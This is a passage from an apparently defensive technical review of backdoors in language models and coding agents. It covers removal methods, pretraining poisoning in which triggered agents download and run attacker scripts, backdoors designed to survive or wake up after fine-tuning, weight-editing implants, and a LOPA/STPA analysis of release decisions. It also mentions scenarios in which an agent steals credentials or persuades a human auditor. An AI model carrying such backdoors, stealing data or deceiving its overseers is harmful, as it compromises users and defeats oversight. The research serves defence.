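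The refusal backdoor was harder to remove. Min, Pham and colleagues got its attack success rate below 3% by increasing *α*, but they could tell the increase was needed only because they knew the trigger. A defender without the trigger who used the original setting would have had no sign that the model still produced the payload on nearly one in five triggered prompts. Choosing a high *α* from the start might solve this problem, but it would somewhat reduce the model's ordinary performance.

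CROW had mixed effects on helpfulness. One Llama-2-7B model's MT-Bench score rose from 2.7 to 3.8 after CROW, while Mistral-7B's fell from 5.2 to 4.5. The backdoors may also have been fairly easy to remove. The researchers planted them with 500 poisoned examples, training only a small set of added weights, and then used a learning rate five times higher to remove them. The Llama models whose backdoors survived SFT in 2026 were trained on far more poisoned data, and no published study compares CROW and SFT on backdoors that strong.

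### Pruning, and planting a second backdoor on purpose

Pruning removes parts of the network instead of retraining them. In the 2018 version for image classifiers, the defender runs clean images through the network, deletes neurons that are rarely active, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. The method works if backdoor neurons are mostly inactive on clean inputs, and Reese and colleagues report that they often are.

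It worked less well on Llama-2. Min, Pham and colleagues tested a version that deletes weights according to their size. This roughly halved the average ASR for the sentiment backdoors but had little effect on the refusal backdoor. It also lowered one sentiment model's MT-Bench score from 2.7 to 2.5.

A backdoor may share parts of a language model with ordinary functions, which would make it hard to delete on its own. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Their overlap scores mean that three to six heads were on both lists. Deleting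 the shared heads to remove the backdoor would probably damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

A defender also has to choose the right parts to prune, and the parts that detect the trigger well may not be the ones that produce the backdoor behavior. In a similar language-switching experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the models' activations down into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily affect the output. Removing other features, in the main stream of information between layers, did stop the language switch.

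A backdoor's internal signal can look different from the behaviour it causes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when triggered. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's activations labelled the triggered text as English through most of the later layers. A defence that looked for signs of French in those layers would have missed the backdoor.

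*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) has the defender plant a second backdoor with a known trigger. This is supposed to draw the model's internal representations of the two backdoors together, so that fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known trigger removes both. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after treatment, with accuracy on clean tasks within 0.5% of the original. But Bouger and colleagues found that how far the removal of one backdoor spread to others depended on which backdoors were involved, so the method may work poorly on some types despite the low average.

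### Whether the backdoor stays away

The figures for BEEAR and CROW were measured soon after treatment, when a low ASR may only mean that the method suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers. Min and colleagues found that the two leading defences, a pruning method and a fine-tuning method, were highly vulnerable to retraining. Restoring the backdoors took less than 1% as many poisoned images as planting them.

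The same researchers also reactivated backdoors by changing the input instead of the weights. Their first version of this attack worked on a clean classifier too, so it was exploiting weaknesses that most classifiers have. They then added a penalty for inputs that also fooled a model whose backdoor had been removed using the real trigger. Studies that claim to find traces of a backdoor in a repaired language model need a similar control, because unusual strings can also make clean models misbehave.

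To make removal last, Min and colleagues proposed moving the repaired model further from the backdoored one. Their method takes a model partway between the two, calculates which weight changes would remove the backdoor there, and applies those changes to the repaired model. This kept the ASR low after retraining in a range of settings. However, the calculation uses a reconstructed trigger, so it requires the trigger search that the other methods were designed to avoid.

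Language models might behave differently from these classifiers, although the Llama backdoors that returned after pirate training suggest a similar problem. Developers could test a removal method by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model, applying the method, and then retraining the copy on a few poisoned examples to see whether the backdoor returns. The result would apply most directly to similar backdoors, but the test would still be worth running before they release a cleaned model, since customers often fine-tune models on data the developer never sees.

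## Backdoors planted in pretraining data and followed to the finished model

Poisoning the pretraining data is the strictest test of the assumption that later training reliably corrects earlier faults, because the backdoor must survive the rest of pretraining, SFT, preference training and sometimes reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Most other experiments skip some of these stages. Zhan and colleagues, for example, planted their backdoor in a model that other developers had already trained to write code, and the 2024 sleeper-agents study planted its backdoors by fine-tuning.

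### Four attacks on chatbots

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, using one of four attacks for each model. They then applied clean SFT and DPO, with data meant to make the models both helpful and safe.

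| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Make the model repeat its private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a hand-written attack got from clean models |
| Make the model answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Make the model favour one product, or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

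Zhang and colleagues count three of the four attacks as persistent, but they call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. By that standard, two of the three backdoors persisted, since the biased comparisons have no trigger and so are not a backdoor. The bias appeared on ordinary questions, where a developer could have found and corrected it, but it still persisted, probably because the later data contained few comparisons of those products or facts.

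The failed attack is the best evidence here in favour of later training. The safety examples came from the same public collection as the harmful requests in the poisoned text, so they trained the models directly against the payload. However, the trigger still often made the poisoned models write incoherent text, which the safety test did not count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the attack failed at least partly because the models could not have produced the payload even without safety training.

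The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A real attacker could plausibly achieve such rates. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its regular data exports, and calculate that this would be 0.27% of a typical open pretraining corpus.

### An agent followed through every stage

Hu and colleagues extended the test from chatbots to command-line agents and added reinforcement learning. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so they could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

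They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poisoned. They then ran SFT on about 144,000 clean examples, including about 15,000 safe responses from a public safety collection, followed by DPO on about 9,400 safety preferences and GRPO on 200 terminal tasks. The table gives Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 tries), averaged over three training runs.

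| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company file path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Company file path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Company file path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Odd punctuation | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Odd punctuation | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
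| Odd punctuation | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

DPO changed these averages by little more than one point. GRPO lowered five of the six, by about four points at most. Yet this reinforcement learning was strong enough to greatly improve the agents' accuracy on ordinary terminal commands, and its learning rate was 40 times the highest that Zhan and colleagues used at this stage.

On a single try, the finished 4-billion-parameter agents produced the payload 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the punctuation. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a single-try rate of 1.8% would give a Pass@32 of about 44%. The measured Pass@32 was 10.5%, so the successes came from about a tenth of the prompts, where the payload appeared on roughly one try in six.

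Hu and colleagues ran several controls. Models pretrained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal requests at any stage after pretraining. When the researchers replaced the punctuation trigger with a neutral identifier and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the poisoned models almost never produced the payload.

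The researchers describe no equivalent control for the file-path trigger, such as the same requests with another company's name in the path. This matters because they tested the two triggers on different kinds of task. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, some of which asked the agent to use a remote setup script, so the payload resembled what the user wanted. For the punctuation trigger, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. This difference in tasks may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Without the control, it is also unclear how often the file-path backdoor would activate on setup requests from other companies.

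The backdoor generalized to paths that never appeared in the poisoned text. After SFT, the attack success rate was 92.0% on those paths and 92.2% on paths that did appear.

Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. After GRPO, the poisoned agents chose the right command name for 67.2% of terminal requests and wrote the whole command exactly as expected for 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent.

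### Model size and the amount of poison

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The trend is clearer for the file-path trigger, where each of the three largest agents had a higher Pass@32 than any of the smaller ones. For the punctuation trigger, the results for different sizes overlap.

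An additional run makes the punctuation results less certain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on less text, with a quarter of the usual poisoning rate, ended with a Pass@32 of 20.8%, higher than any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the full rate and slightly higher than the best 4-billion-parameter one. Chance differences between training runs can evidently be as large as the effect of model size.

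The result at the lowest poisoning rate in the main experiment has the same problem. With 0.0005% of the corpus poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the punctuation trigger, and never on the same tasks without it. That is about 14 of 1,000 prompts and about 22 of 32,000 responses. The result comes from one training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. So the backdoor can persist at this poisoning rate, but one run is not enough to tell how often it would.

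How the models learned the association mattered much more than these differences in rate. Hu and colleagues also trained models on an equal amount of poisoned text that presented the association differently. With that text, the 4-billion-parameter agents' Pass@32 after all training was 3.2% instead of 92.7% for the file path, and 0.0% instead of 10.5% for the punctuation. A failed attempt to plant a backdoor in pretraining is therefore weak evidence that later training would remove one planted more effectively.

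### Why the backdoor appeared after SFT

In most of the models, the backdoor was barely visible until SFT. The largest models averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but two of the three runs were below 5% and the third was already at 85%. After SFT, all three were above 83%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation format, which the models learned only during SFT. Before SFT, the models scored close to zero on ordinary terminal requests, so they were unlikely to produce a malicious command reliably either. The clean SFT examples taught them to answer requests with commands, a skill the backdoor needed because its payload was a command.

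A low attack success rate after pretraining is therefore very poor evidence of safety. A developer who tested the trigger before and after SFT would see the payload appear only after SFT and might reasonably blame the SFT data, even though those data were clean.

The rise does not show that SFT strengthened the association between trigger and payload, because SFT may have made the association visible even while weakening it. Hu and colleagues did not separate these two effects. An experiment could do so by teaching the format with a very short round of SFT, measuring the backdoor, and then continuing with the rest of the examples. If the attack success rate rose and then fell, the later part of SFT would be removing a backdoor that the earlier part had exposed.

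Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty. Most of their attacks targeted conversations, so they could report only sample outputs for the pretrained models. Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Backdoors that need a skill the model learns in a later stage are harder to study, but they are the ones that matter most in an agent.

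### Backdoors designed to wait for adaptation

The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the later training and benefited from it by luck. An attacker who supplies a finished model can instead plan for the customer's adaptation. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers whose backdoor stays dormant until a customer adapts the model to a new task.

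The customer adapts the model through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The customer instead learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, and adds it to each image so that the model performs the new task. The backdoor activates only if the image has both a learned pattern and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. After adaptation to a set of photographs with ten categories, a backdoored ResNet50 model classified 98.66% of triggered images as cars. A clean model adapted the same way did so for 12.44%.

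Before adaptation, the trigger had no visible effect. The attack success rate was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model and roughly what chance would give on the original task, which has 1,000 categories. The comparison with clean models supports the claim that the backdoor was dormant. The success rate after adaptation was measured on a different task, so the two rates are not a direct before-and-after comparison.

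A customer might even prefer the backdoored model. After adaptation, its accuracy on clean images from the new task was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean model, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar images. Two detection tools also failed to flag any of the six backdoored models that Yang and colleagues tested them on.

Since the weights stay frozen, this kind of adaptation cannot remove a backdoor. Yang and colleagues separately tested a defence that retrains the weights on clean images, and the attack success rate on the ResNet50 model was 99.10% afterwards. Another defence stopped the attack on a smaller model but reduced that model's accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%.

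The attack works only if the attacker has a fair idea of the customer's task and the customer follows the supplier's scheme for matching old categories to new ones. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

In language models, fine-tuning can activate planted behaviour without any trigger in the input. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small models so that unwanted behaviour would appear after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. One model inserted an advertisement in 0.3% of its responses before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, but in only 0.6% when fine-tuned on general instructions instead.

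They also altered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model so that fine-tuning would remove its safety training. Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 94.7%. The unaltered model's rate also rose, from 4.4% to 24.2%, so fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety to some extent even without tampering. Strictly, these are not backdoors, because after fine-tuning the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, where a test could find it. But a customer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would miss it.

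Li and colleagues point out that this attack had been tried only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar effect in a tampered 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning it on encyclopedia text activated the planted behaviour within 100 updates, and the attack success rate was still high after 1,500. Fine-tuning on programming examples barely activated the behaviour, and the effect soon faded. The attack on this model was not designed to respond to fine-tuning, so this effect may have been unintended.

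Research on image models also shows both outcomes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) cites work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens or erases backdoors, as well as attacks that stay dormant until fine-tuning. Whether a customer's training helps or harms therefore depends on the customer's data and on the planted behaviour, which the customer usually doesn't know about.

### Why SFT nearly erased other backdoors

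These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which SFT brought the attack success rate close to zero. The amount of clean training does not explain the difference. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor in Llama with at most 100,000 clean examples, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived five passes through about 144,000 examples.

A better explanation, as in the SFT experiments, is whether the later data opposed the payload. Hu and colleagues' safety data covered harmful conversations. Later training probably didn't discourage the agent from downloading and running a script during routine work, and the terminal examples trained it to write commands of the same general kind.

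The strength of the planted backdoor also matters. At the main poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues' models saw roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When the researchers used only 250, they found no payload after SFT in any model they tested. Souly and colleagues had planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, but they measured it before any post-training. The two findings are compatible, because a small number of documents may plant a simple backdoor without producing a more complicated action in a finished agent. Hu and colleagues had no reliable measurement before SFT, so they could not determine whether SFT erased the weaker backdoor or the model never learned it.

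Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of metric. The punctuation backdoor has a Pass@32 of 10.5%, which suggests substantial survival, but many studies would count its single-try rate of 1.8% as near-erasure. A test of 100 prompts with one try each would produce about two successes on average, and none about one time in six. The file-path backdoor succeeded on half of all single tries, so it would not look erased under any metric.

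### Limits of the pretraining experiments

Hu and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters and was a weak agent, writing the exact expected command for only 11.5% of requests. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success kept rising with model size, which is a reasonable concern but a long extrapolation from three small models. Commercial developers also train on far more text, often with a late phase of carefully selected data, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how that phase would affect a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' models are larger but were trained on only about 5% of the text in the full pretraining run they imitated.

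The agents' payload was also a fixed command with a fixed web address, which a model can memorise. A backdoor that inserts a different security hole into each program would have to adapt to the surrounding code, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining could plant a lasting backdoor of this kind. They checked the agents' commands by searching the responses for the payload and having another language model judge a sample, not by running them on real machines. The model judged almost all of the sample to be executable.

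Both studies used SFT and DPO with a publicly available collection of safety data from 2022. Neither used a commercial developer's safety training, and neither added red-teaming or adversarial training. A larger programme would cover many more situations and might include refusals to run unknown scripts, which would train an agent directly against this payload.

Only developers with large training runs can close most of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers add harmless backdoors to their pretraining data, at several poisoning rates, and measure which ones remain in the finished model. Because the developer would know each trigger, it could measure how well its own later training removes backdoors of those kinds.

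## How far a safety analysis may rely on later training

Suppose a company is turning another developer's model into a coding agent, and its safety analysis lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and red-teaming as safeguards against a backdoor from the supplier. The analyst has to estimate how much each one reduces the risk. Overestimating the reduction could lead the company to release an agent that still steals passwords, but assuming no reduction would ignore experiments in which later training cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 80% or more.

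### What it means to give a safeguard credit

Chemical engineers use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to assign numerical credit to safeguards. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *overview of conditional modifiers* describes an analysis that combines how often the cause occurs, how likely each layer of protection is to fail, and how severe the consequence would be. Analysts follow conservative rules to make and combine these estimates. If a tank overfills once in ten years and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, they would expect a spill about once in 1,000 years.

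That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards qualify. AIChE's *LOPA* requires each layer to be effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating event and the components of other layers. Primatech, a consultancy, adds that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard scenario but not for another. So an analyst can't use a single figure for safety training across all faults. For example, the training might deserve a lot of credit for preventing rude answers but none for preventing an agent from uploading a settings file.

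An analyst can apply LOPA to a known backdoor by treating each appearance of the trigger as a demand on the safeguard, which here is the later training. The safeguard fails if the payload follows, so the ASR after training is the safeguard's probability of failure. If the trigger reaches the agent ten times a year and the ASR is 20%, the analyst should expect two thefts a year. For a backdoor that nobody has measured, the analyst would have to guess the failure probability.

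STPA does not use these probabilities. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) defines risk by how well the controls can enforce safety constraints on the system. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Their example is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This kind of calculation suits backdoors even less, because an attacker can choose when the trigger appears.

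In STPA, relying on a stage therefore means arguing that it works as a corrective loop, which can both detect the fault and remove it. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's earlier book, gives the example of a chemical reactor that can overheat if the catalyst flows without cooling water. The software must command the water valve to open first, but the valve might stick, so the software has to check that water is flowing before it opens the catalyst valve. Similarly, a record that safety training finished does not establish that the training removed a backdoor.

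Some researchers have already applied STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an agent that works inside an AI company and might steal its code. The analysis covers only deployment, not training, but one of its scenarios is very similar to relying on unverified safety training. In that scenario, software resets the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact, and the software continues without checking that the reset worked. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI development as well as deployment, and includes the decisions of data and model teams. An analysis of backdoors needs this wider scope because much of the planting and correction happens before deployment.

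Mylius also found in 2025 that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops and expert discussions but did not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may have changed their methods since then.

### Conditions for credit

STPA and LOPA, together with the experiments on backdoors, suggest six conditions. They are a proposal rather than an established standard. A training stage should receive credit against a particular kind of backdoor only if:

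1. the stage comes after the attacker plants the backdoor;
2. it can reach the model's behaviour on triggered inputs;
3. the developer has measured its effect on test backdoors in the same pipeline;
4. the measurement distinguishes removal from suppression;
5. the stage does not activate the backdoor;
6. the stage is independent of other stages that receive credit.

The condition about timing rules out any credit for training against some attacks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports on Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing a model's stored weights without retraining. Changes to fewer than ten rarely active neurons were enough. In one demonstration, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The edited model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

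Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. They would need write access to the stored weights, which they could gain through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that trains its own models is therefore exposed too. Earlier safety training cannot correct changes made to the weights after the last training run.

An analyst should therefore list the places where a backdoor could enter before giving any stage credit. For the coding agent, the list might look like this:

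| Where the backdoor enters | Training that could still correct it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's training | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
| The company's SFT data | Reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
| The tasks or scoring program for reinforcement learning | Adversarial training |
| The stored weights, after all training | None |

An analyst who relies on later training to remove a backdoor should be able to name how that training could affect the triggered behaviour, such as through data that contain the trigger or examples that penalise the payload. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data could affect a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in this way, but would do little against one that stole credentials. If the training could affect the backdoor only through drift in the weights, the analyst has no basis for predicting the size of the effect and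 must measure it.

Measurements from someone else's pipeline are a weak substitute for the developer's own, because backdoor persistence can depend on the details of training. In the Llama experiments, it varied with the learning rate and even between checkpoints. The developer should plant test backdoors in a copy of the model, run the planned training on it, and measure the final checkpoint. Testing this way also makes the safeguard auditable, as LOPA requires.

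The number of tests limits how far a safety analysis can rely on a good result. If the true ASR is *p*, the chance of seeing no payloads in *n* independent triggered tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 100 tests without a payload still allow an ASR of about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a payload.

Even this limit applies only to the kind of input the developer tested. After SFT, the smallest agent in the study by Zhan and colleagues had an ASR of 0% when the trigger appeared at the first possible point and 8% when it appeared at a random point. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the ASR was at most 3%.

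Running thousands of prompts against one test backdoor also provides little evidence about other backdoors. If a developer planted 20 backdoors, chosen at random from those it might face, and training removed them all, up to about 14% of the wider group could still survive training, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 5% would take 59 successful removals in a row. These calculations are optimistic because an attacker's backdoor is not a random draw.

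The developer should then retrain the copy, as Min and colleagues did with image classifiers, to find out whether training removed the test backdoors or only suppressed them. Suppression may still be useful if the developer hosts the model itself and never trains it again, although unusual inputs might bring the payload back. If customers can fine-tune the model, the safety analysis should rely on suppression much less.

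A safety analysis should stop relying on safety training if the model's weights change afterwards. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in the system or its surroundings, and recommends monitoring the assumptions on which a design's safety depends. If safety training has only suppressed a backdoor, one of those assumptions is that nobody will train the model further.

The intended safeguard can also cause the problem. STPA analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe: the controller doesn't provide it, provides it when doing so creates a hazard, gets the timing or order wrong, or stops too soon or continues too long. Clean SFT can be unsafe in the second way, because it can expose a dormant backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents. An analyst who thinks of SFT only as a safeguard would probably consider just the first way, where the company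 skips it. The analysis should therefore give no credit for a low ASR measured before a stage that teaches the model new skills, and the developer has to measure again afterwards.

### Why two reductions cannot simply be multiplied

Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent is a good example of why independence matters. Supervised fine-tuning cut its ASR from 100% to 20%, a reduction of 80%. Suppose an analyst assumes that reinforcement learning will achieve the same reduction independently. The predicted ASR is

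100% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Reinforcement learning left the measured attack success rate unchanged at 20%. If the trigger reaches the agent ten times a year, the analyst would predict one theft every two and a half years, but the measured rate implies two a year.

The analyst makes two mistakes. Nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could achieve an 80% reduction, and even if it could, that would not justify the multiplication. In 100 triggered sessions, for example, the link between trigger and payload might be fragile in 80 and robust in 20. If each stage alone stops the payload only in the 80 fragile sessions, separate tests would correctly find an 80% reduction for each. The two stages together would still leave an ASR of 20%, because both fail in the same sessions.

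More generally, two stages that each leave an ASR of 20% on their own could leave anything from 0% to 20% together, provided that neither undoes the other's effect. The figure of 4% is correct only in the special case where they fail independently. A correct calculation would use the second stage's failure rate on the backdoors that survived the first:

ASR after both = ASR after SFT × (ASR after both / ASR after SFT)

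The ratio in brackets was 1 for the 7-billion-parameter agent, about 0.9 for the smallest and about 1.1 for the largest, though neither of the last two differs reliably from 1. The formula is true by definition, so a developer can't use it to predict anything until someone has run both stages in order. The developer may as well then give the whole sequence a single amount of credit, based on the final ASR.

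Later stages are likely to fail together because clean SFT and clean reinforcement learning both lack the trigger, and a red team from the same company may test the same everyday tasks. Leveson calls failures with a shared cause common-mode failures and notes that they can defeat redundancy. Adding another stage that also omits the trigger may therefore provide very little extra protection.

LOPA also requires each safeguard to be independent of the initiating event. In the aircraft with the faulty batteries, a control system was supposed to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. Similarly, an insider who planted a backdoor might also control the preference data that the company relies on to correct it, and could reverse the judgements on triggered prompts.

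### A release decision worked through

Applying STPA to the coding agent shows where these conditions matter. The loss is the theft of a customer's credentials. The hazard is a state, such as a deployed agent being able to send credentials to an outsider, that could lead to that loss under worst-case conditions. Inverting the hazard gives the system's main constraint, that the agent must not send credentials outside the customer's systems.

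The control structure has several levels:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager | The release | Approve, delay or withdraw it | Test reports and training records |
| Training team | The training software | Choose data, start or stop training | Training error, rewards, benchmark scores, red-team findings |
| Training software | The model's weights | Adjust them | Error or reward on training inputs |
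| Deployed agent | Files and the command line | Read, edit, run commands | File contents and command output |
| Permission system | The agent's access | Allow or block a command | The command that the agent requests |

As before, the unsafe control action is approving release while the trigger still works. Leveson and Thomas advise that the description of an unsafe control action should contain the true state of the system, so it should not say that the manager approves release because safety training is complete. The manager's mistaken belief that completed training makes release safe belongs in the next step, where the analyst explains how the action could come about.

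In one such loss scenario, the supplier's model contains a backdoor, and the company runs SFT and reinforcement learning on clean data. Benchmark scores improve and the red team finds nothing, but no test has contained the trigger. The training team marks safety training as complete. The release manager takes this to mean that any fault from the supplier is gone, and approves the release. Later, an attacker gets the trigger comment into a customer's file, and the agent uploads the credentials.

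Everyone in this scenario follows the procedure, but the procedure wrongly treats a finished control action as a successful one. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, especially when there is no feedback on whether the action worked. For security, they also ask analysts to consider how an adversary could affect the feedback. Here, the supplier could choose a trigger that the company's tests are unlikely to include.

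A loss can also occur after a sound decision to release a model. Suppose the company thoroughly tests a clean model and the release manager approves it, but someone edits the stored weights before deployment. STPA treats this release as a control action that the system executes improperly. Checking that the deployed file matches the tested one would help, but more safety training before approval would not.

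Commercial pressure could lead to the same loss. Mylius describes a team that detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants the work finished. The team convinces itself that closer monitoring will be enough. A release manager who receives a suspicious but inconclusive red-team result might reason similarly, particularly close to a launch date. The remedy in that case is to give someone outside the product team the authority to stop the release.

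These scenarios lead to constraints that the company can check:

| Constraint | What it could prevent or reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of all training data and reject data of unknown origin | Poisoned examples added to the company's own training | Poison in the supplier's data, or from a trusted source |
| Compare the weights with a trusted reference before deployment and after every update | Edits to the stored model | A backdoor already in the reference |
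| Run the full pipeline on copies with planted test backdoors, then retrain the copies | Training that fails to remove those backdoors, or only suppresses them | Backdoors unlike the planted ones |
| Limit the agent's access to files, commands and the network | Harmful actions, whatever the trigger | Harm through access that the agent needs |

Microsoft's advice supports comparing weights. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous edits when told to look for them, but that reliable detection required the original weights. According to Microsoft, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to make large changes to a few groups of weights. That difference should help detect edits like Lazarus, but it may not help detect a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data, which could change the weights as broadly as any other fine-tuning.

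Unlike any of the training stages, limited permissions act on the harmful command itself, so they work without detecting the trigger. The company can also test them without knowing the trigger, by running an upload command and checking that the network blocks it. This makes it much easier to show that the safeguard is effective and auditable. The safeguard is also fairly independent of training, because a stronger backdoor does not weaken the network block.

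If the block fails one time in 100 and the agent's ASR is 20%, the chance of a theft each time the trigger appears falls from 20% to 0.2%. Multiplying the two rates is reasonable because the safeguards work in different ways, but the company would still have to look for shared causes of failure. For example, an attacker with access to the company's systems might be able to change both the weights and the network settings.

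Restricting permissions also has limits, because a coding agent has to read and change code, and a payload that inserts a security hole may need no unusual access. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact commands, but people can make mistakes or trust the agent too readily. In one of Mylius's scenarios, an agent persuades a human auditor to accept a suspicious solution. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring during use.

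This analysis need not be a large project. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Planting and retraining test backdoors would add to the cost, especially for a large model, but a company could start with the payloads that would do the most damage.

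### Suppliers who prepare for later training

Much of the evidence that later training removes backdoors comes from backdoors that researchers did not design to survive it. A supplier who plants a backdoor and expects customers to fine-tune the model has good reason to design one that does. Zhan and colleagues simulated such a supplier by preparing some of their backdoored models to withstand later training before release. The simulated supplier knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software it would run in, but had no access to the developer's training data.

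| Agent | Ordinary backdoor, ASR after SFT | Prepared backdoor, ASR after SFT | Prepared backdoor, ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 37% | 36% |

For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the reduction was 80% without preparation and at most 26% with it. This difference was not visible in the agent's ordinary work, as both versions solved 9% of the standard software problems after all the training.

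*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that kept over 99% of its effectiveness through several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while representative earlier attacks lost 50% to 70%. In one comparison, clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task reduced an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 70%, but the paper's own backdoor stayed at 100%.

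Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, studied backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the kind against which safety training works best. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a defence cut an earlier backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.1% to 14.4%. Their own attack withstood all seven defences they tried. Across eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they report its average ASR as 93.9% in their abstract and 96.5% in their introduction. A backdoor may therefore survive even when safety data directly oppose its payload, if the attacker has planned for that training.

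All three teams tested attacks they had designed themselves, so independent replications would be stronger evidence. Preparation was also much less effective in Zhan and colleagues' smallest agent than in the 7-billion-parameter one. But a supplier can try several methods and release only the model in which the attack works best, so average results may understate the risk.

How much credit an analysis should give later training therefore depends on the attacker as well as the backdoor. If the attacker can only add documents to the public web, results for ordinary backdoors are a reasonable starting point, provided that the developer reproduces them. If the attacker is a supplier, who controls the finished weights and can test them before release, an analyst following LOPA's conservative approach should use results for prepared backdoors. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, that would mean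 assuming that about three-quarters of triggered sessions still produce the payload.

### How much credit a large reduction deserves

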